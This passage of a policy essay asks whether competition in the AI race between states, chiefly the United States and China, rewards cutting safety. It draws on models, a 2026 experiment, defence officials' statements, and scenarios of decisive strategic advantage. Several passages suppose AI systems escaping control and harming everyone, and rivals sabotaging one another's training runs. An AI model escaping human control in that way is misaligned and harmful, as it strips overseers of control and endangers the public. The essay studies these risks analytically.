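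In this model, splitting the same resources among more firms makes matters worse because the industry as a whole shifts towards speed. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can help in some circumstances. Governments have fewer of these remedies because countries such as the United States and China cannot merge.

In *The Suicide Region*, Tan applies the same kind of reasoning to the United States and China themselves. Standard investment theory predicts that an investor facing great uncertainty will delay, because waiting brings information. Both countries have instead sped up AI development, while acknowledging that the technology could be catastrophic. Tan explains this as a preemption game, in which a player that waits for more information risks letting its rival move first.

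In all of these models, the players look ahead and choose. No player loses its place to a more reckless successor or copies a rival because that rival has done well. Having only two players is therefore not a problem for these models, though it was a serious one for the evolutionary race model.

### What people do in a race

In an experiment reported in July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han tested whether people behave like this. They matched people online in 172 pairs, and each person played a company racing against the other's. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half and earned more points. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of ending the race. The player in front then won 100 points, or the two split them if they were level.

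A winner who had cut safety could lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of unsafe rounds, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who were always safe would get about 59 points each. Two who were always unsafe would average about 61 points at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, 27 at 60 per cent and 7 at 90 per cent.

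Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would be safer at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, and that people who liked gambling would cut safety more often. The results supported neither. People cut safety almost exactly as often at 90 per cent as at 60, although constant unsafe play was much worse for players at 90. They cut it somewhat more often at 10 per cent, a condition the researchers added later.

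The more interesting findings come from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns the researchers hadn't predicted and is more likely to mistake chance for a real effect. The clearest is that players tended to cut safety after their rival had done so. In the main analyses, an unsafe choice by the rival roughly doubled the odds that a player would make one in the next round, so someone who would otherwise have cut safety half the time would do so two thirds of the time. In an analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others from the start, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

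The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* implies. After a round where both players had been safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of cutting safety by about a quarter. This result was barely significant, and no longer so when the researchers left out how each player had started. Among players who had just cut safety themselves, the estimated effect was reversed, and those in front were slightly more likely to do it again.

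The fitted selection strength of β = 0.01 doesn't measure how readily people copy success. Each person faced one rival in one race, whereas the model assumes that people can watch a hundred players and copy the most successful.

The experiment shows that people can come to match each other's recklessness within a few rounds, even when no player is eliminated. It doesn't show how often governments would do the same. The players saw exactly what their rival had chosen in the last round, which governments almost never do. They also risked only their own winnings, so the game is much closer to using faulty targeting software than to building an AI system that escapes control and harms everyone. And they had only two moves, so they couldn't offer each other a deal.

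### What defence officials say

American defence officials describe their haste as a response to rivals. When the Pentagon launched its AI platform GenAI.mil in December 2025, its research chief, Emil Michael, said, "There is no prize for second place" in the global race for AI dominance, according to the Department of War. A month later, in the memorandum where he ranked slowness as a greater danger than imperfect alignment, Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future "and therefore speed wins". He told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and to rank AI projects by speed and impact. He wanted new versions to reach the forces faster than an enemy could adapt.

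The presidential memorandum of June 2026 is less one-sided. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, note that one of its four pillars is assurance, which means making sure that AI systems are reliable and controllable. But the memorandum names no office for this work and directs no money to it, while it requires new models to enter service within a month. The navy followed in July with an AI strategy that one official said would help it keep outpacing its competitors. The strategy will "push risk determinations to the lowest level" (U.S. Navy, *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data*, 2026), which is close to the opposite of how the navy's own submarine safety programme handles risk.

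These officials are afraid of losing first place, and Hegseth names no rival country in the unclassified text of his memorandum. Michael's remark describes the kind of race that Emery-Xu and colleagues find most dangerous, where a small lead decides everything. It is uncertain whether military AI is like that. Kane and Chaudhry think that how widely an army adopts a technology matters more than whether it fields the most advanced system first.

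The officials may also have other motives. Hegseth calls many of the rules he wants to remove relics of older technology, and a government that dislikes regulation would probably want to cut them even without a rival. Talk of a race also helps win budgets. We can't tell from public statements how much of the haste comes from fear.

There is now better evidence that testing has fallen behind. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the Pentagon's test office in the first half of 2026. In February that office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast track for new weapons, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports from another GAO study that the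 office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reports that the same study found AI projects don't always follow the Pentagon's own guidelines closely.

Hurrying hasn't always made AI projects faster. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon set a July 2026 deadline for first demonstrations of its main AI projects and missed it. They also expect soldiers to bypass models if nobody has worked out how those models fail.

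### Recklessness as a choice

If selection made states reckless by eliminating careful ones, persuading one government to be careful would achieve little, because a reckless state would eventually replace it. A government that cuts safety because it fears falling behind can change course and survive, though this may be hard. In the example with the 10 per cent chance of attack, both governments chose freely but were still stuck. Better information about each other, or an agreement that both could check, could let them change course.

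Better information eased American fears of a "missile gap" but did not undo the policies those fears had encouraged. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. Satellite photographs then showed that the Soviet Union had very few, and by September 1961 American intelligence had lowered its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

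Agreements without inspection are fragile. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them. The treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet government secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 Soviet citizens. The United States suffered no visible harm from giving up a whole class of weapons while its rival cheated, though having nuclear weapons made that decision much easier.

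Outsiders can't see whether a country has skipped a safety test, which makes it hard for governments to copy each other's recklessness and would also make a treaty on AI testing hard to check. Inspectors could more easily count the chips in large data centres. This could limit how fast a country builds new models, but it wouldn't show whether anyone had tested them. Emery-Xu and colleagues' result also suggests that if inspections showed two rivals they were almost level, they might race harder unless they had also agreed on limits.

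An agreement also has to be worth keeping for the country that is behind. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact where the laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly promises civilian nuclear technology to countries that forgo the bomb. The modeled pact needs no outside enforcer as long as both sides gain more by keeping it than by breaking it. When the prize for coming first is large, though, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too wide nor too narrow.

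## Whether AI could make state death common again

State death has been rare since 1945 under conditions that include nuclear deterrence, a legal ban on conquest, American support for that ban, and economies that depend less on land than before. Any of these conditions could change. Conquest could become politically acceptable again, or advanced AI could make it easy.

### How conquest could return

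Fazal credits the norm against conquest with most of the decline in state death. In *Conquest Is Back* (2025), she warned that this norm, a pillar of the postwar order, is "now crumbling". She expects attempts to take a whole country, like Russia's in 2022, to stay rare for now. She worries more about small seizures because other governments barely respond to them, and she thinks the weak reaction to the annexation of Crimea in 2014 may have contributed to the full invasion. If the norm keeps weakening, she expects the most danger for buffer states, such as Mongolia and Kuwait, and for places that few governments recognise, such as Taiwan.

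Fazal thinks the norm still has some force, since governments that break it usually deny doing so. Vladimir Putin argues that Ukraine isn't a real state, and Rwanda's president insists that his country has nothing to do with the rebels who seize land in Congo. Fazal thinks the norm will end when governments stop making such excuses.

Schultz describes three channels through which conquest could spread.

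- **Power.** A strong state with large ambitions takes land and grows stronger. Smaller states may join in, as Hungary did alongside Nazi Germany, and rivals may seize land to limit the conqueror's gains.
- **Credibility.** Weak states depend on strong ones to defend them, and aggressors may stop believing that anyone will. But a United States that gave up on Ukraine might still defend Guyana against Venezuela.
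- **Norms.** One conquest can make the next easier to justify. Schultz cites a survey in which Chinese respondents were likelier to call force against Taiwan morally justified if the researchers had first prompted them to think about Russia's invasion.

Schultz also finds that new border disputes become extremely rare once two neighbours have gone twenty years without one, partly because police, tax offices and traders on both sides come to rely on the border. About 80 per cent of neighbouring pairs have such settled borders, so he considers a general unravelling of borders the least likely outcome. Hathaway and Patrick (2025), in *Is the Prohibition on the Use of Force Collapsing?*, also find a wholesale collapse implausible, though they expect states that lose faith in the law to arm themselves, perhaps with nuclear weapons.

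### Conquest and coercion in 2026

In December 2026, almost five years into Russia's full-scale war against it, Ukraine was still a state. Cecire (2026), in *Russia is Still Fighting its War Against Ukraine*, calls Russia's demands "structurally unachievable". In November, The Moscow Times' Russian service (2026) reported that talks had stalled over Moscow's demand for about 5,200 square kilometres of the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, that its army had failed to capture. That area is less than 1 per cent of Ukraine, although Russia already holds far more.

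American diplomacy has been less reassuring. Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026) describes an October plan that would create the zone and ease sanctions on Russia. Meduza's *Ukraine rejects U.S. proposal to redraw Donetsk and Luhansk borders* (2026) reports that in November Kyiv turned down a change that would have let Russia claim it had captured both regions. *US Proposes Ceding Donbas for NATO Membership, Zelenskyy says* (Vlahos, 2026) reports President Zelensky's later statement that American negotiators had asked whether Ukraine would leave the Donbas in return for NATO membership. Such a deal would preserve the Ukrainian state, but it would also be what Fazal warns about, a transfer of land by force with the approval of a country that used to defend the norm.

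The United States itself threatened for months to seize Greenland. In September, President Trump signed an agreement with Denmark and Greenland that lets American forces expand their bases and reaffirms Danish sovereignty, according to ABC News' *What to know about the agreement signed by President Trump* (2026). The agreement still needs parliamentary approval. In January, American troops had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flown him to New York for trial. His vice-president took over, and Venezuela remained a state.

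Strong states can therefore get much of what they want without ending another country's statehood. *Puppet Sovereigns and Occupation by Proxy* (Vishchyk and Pizzi, 2026) examines whether a foreign power can occupy a country by controlling a previously legitimate government. If this became common, many governments could lose their independence without a rise in state deaths.

The norm against conquest might also survive only for some states. Between 1815 and 1914, European empires never conquered land from one another's established colonies, but they subjugated non-European peoples with great violence. In *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves*, Goettlich (2025) concludes that governments are more likely to change how they apply the norm than to abandon it. If today's great powers spared each other but conquered weak states, the states that died would mostly be ones that aren't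 in the AI race.

Even if states died as often as they did from 1816 to 1945, and cautious states died twice as often as reckless ones, selection by death would take about 1,100 years. It could matter within a decade only if a technology let one state overpower the others.

### Decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could disarm or dominate every rival. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects arguments that AI could provide this advantage and that its holder could then keep it indefinitely.

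The usual argument starts with AI that does AI research. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of a first-class artificial researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year, and a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old pace. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons.

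But five years of progress in software won't produce five years' worth of weapons. An AI might design a better submarine detector in an afternoon, but someone would still have to build thousands of them and put them in the ocean. Rendall and colleagues report this objection from Fearon and others, who point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. The objection is weaker if AI also speeds up factories, but whether it will is harder to judge than progress in software.

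Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two sizes of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower others with cyberattacks or drones but couldn't disarm a nuclear power, while a state with a "strategic monopoly" could disarm nuclear powers too. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so subnuclear dominance could make state death common in most of the world even if the United States and China survived. Selection between those two requires a strategic monopoly.

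### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

A nuclear power is safe from conquest as long as some of its weapons would survive a surprise attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could find submarines by making the ocean "transparent", locate mobile missile launchers, and improve missile defence enough to stop any missiles that survived the attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that autonomous weapons could disable command systems very quickly.

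The attacker would need near-perfect results. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one. If the chances are independent, it has a 60 per cent chance of sinking all ten. At 99 per cent each, that rises to 90 per cent, but a single surviving submarine could still destroy many cities. Against a hundred mobile launchers, a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one gives a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. A good missile defence would lower this requirement, but nobody could test it against a real retaliation beforehand.

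A formula from Tan's preemption model shows how much the chance of success matters. Let π be the probability that a first strike disarms the rival, V the value of doing so, D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I the cost of the attack. If waiting is worth about zero, striking pays only when

V > (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Set D at 100 and I at 1, figures chosen only for illustration.

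| Chance that the strike disarms the rival | Prize needed to make it worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 10% | 910 |
| 50% | 102 |
| 90% | 12 |
| 99% | 2 |

If an attack had an even chance of success, a government would need a prize worth more than the damage it would suffer if it failed. At a 99 per cent chance, a small prize would be enough. AI could therefore greatly improve an attacker's chances without making an attack sensible, and a further improvement could then remove most of the protection that the risk of failure gives other states.

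Tan argues that the race to artificial general intelligence lacks this restraint because the winner would dominate the loser so completely that no one could retaliate. This assumes that the winner could defeat nuclear deterrence, which is disputed. Fearon thinks countermeasures would prevent the winner from doing so.

Some countermeasures take years. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. A country that learned in 2027 that its submarines were visible couldn't replace them by 2028. But it could use decoys or move its launchers more often, and AI might help it hide them.

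A state that fears losing its nuclear weapons could also prepare to launch its missiles as soon as it detects an attack. This needs little new equipment, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that such a state has to take ambiguous signs of attack more seriously. A false alarm could then start a nuclear war in which many states might die, cautious and reckless alike.

Rendall and colleagues compare people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a good reason to distrust confident answers, including the claim that superintelligence would end nuclear deterrence.

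### Whether rivals would stop the leader

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to act before anyone gains a strategic monopoly. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival approaching dominance could corrupt the rival's training runs, attack the power supply of its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists, since data centres are hard to protect and burying one could make construction take three to five times as long.

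Others doubt that the threat would work, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, whose reply is titled *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Rendall and colleagues, who cite that reply, consider it unclear whether cyberattacks would work, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They add that leaders might take the risk if the danger became obvious, as American leaders did in the Cuban missile crisis. But unlike the missiles in Cuba, which showed up clearly in photographs, a training run about to produce superintelligence may look much like any other.

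If the threat did work, it could put reckless states at a disadvantage. Rivals would have two reasons to attack a state's AI project: it might succeed and let that state dominate them, or the AI might escape control and harm everyone. A state could remove the second reason by showing that it had its AI under control. A visibly careless state would invite sabotage and could lose the time it had saved by skipping tests.

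### What a change within ten years would require

For selection by state death to raise the share of reckless states from 10 to 90 per cent in ten years, the annual death rate of cautious states would have to exceed that of reckless ones by about 44 percentage points. If there were 180 cautious states and 20 reckless ones, and no reckless state died and no new states appeared, about 178 cautious states would have to disappear in that decade. That is almost 18 a year, compared with one violent state death every 12 or 13 years since 1945.

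Between 1938 and 1941, Germany took over about ten of the world's roughly 65 states, or about 5 per cent a year. A gap of 44 percentage points in annual death rates would be about nine times as large. It would also have to last three times as long, and the reckless states would always have to be spared.

An ordinary series of wars couldn't plausibly do this, but a single contest could if one state gained a decisive strategic advantage, defeated all the others and imposed its own habits on them. The reckless share of the world could then jump to 100 per cent in a year, though it would fall to zero if the winner was cautious.

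This wouldn't be selection in the sense the evolutionary argument needs, because selection makes a small advantage reliable through repetition. Suppose cutting safety gives a state a 60 per cent chance of beating a cautious rival. Over a hundred separate contests, reckless states would have about a 97 per cent chance of winning the majority. In a single contest, the cautious state would have a 40 per cent chance of winning. The result would also depend on the two countries' wealth, computer chips and engineers, and on luck. The winner's testing rules would spread along with its other practices, whether or not they had helped it win.

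The reckless state also has to control what it builds. Suppose a reckless winner loses control of its AI 30 per cent of the time and a cautious winner 5 per cent. The contest then has a 42 per cent chance (0.6 × 0.7) of ending with a reckless state in charge and a 38 per cent chance (0.4 × 0.95) of ending with a cautious one in charge. In the remaining 20 per cent of cases, neither state is in charge. These numbers are invented, but they show how a state that is clearly faster can be only slightly more likely to survive.

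A winner might let the other states survive. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, but the United States never launched one. The comparison is imperfect, since the United States had only about fifty bombs in 1948 and couldn't have been sure of winning. A state with a much larger advantage might still prefer to leave its rivals in place and only forbid them to build advanced AI. With no one left to race, it would also have less reason to keep cutting safety.

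Falling behind could therefore be fatal if AI can give one state a decisive strategic advantage, but this changes the rest of the argument. The original conclusion was that reckless states would replace cautious ones whatever anyone wanted. But the outcome of a single contest between two or three governments depends heavily on what they want and agree to. Fear of losing could still make them reckless. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that some officials would accept a double-digit percent chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. By their account, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

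### States that survive in name

Competition could also change states profoundly without destroying any of them. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve their citizens partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. If AI systems took over most of this work, a government could neglect its citizens without becoming weaker. It would keep its seat at the United Nations, and perhaps its elections, but its citizens would have much less influence over it.

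Countries that live off oil suggest how this could happen. A government that gets most of its money from taxes on wages loses revenue when its people become poor, while one that gets most of it from oil can ignore them more easily, as long as it can pay its soldiers. If the money came from data centres and machines did the soldiers' work, a government might not even need a loyal army. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, shows that such revenue doesn't have to corrupt a state.

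Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between states to add to the pressure to replace people. They could be right even if state death stays rare, because states could copy rivals that replace people, or those rivals could grow faster. But the claim then depends on how large the advantage from replacing people would be and whether governments could recognise it. The evidence that states copy their rivals' military methods doesn't settle either question.

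Giving up human influence may also be harder to reverse than cutting safety. Voters who dislike a government's testing rules can elect another government. But if the state no longer needed their taxes and labour, it might ignore the election result, and they would have few other ways to put pressure on it. Voters have the most power to prevent this while the government still needs them.
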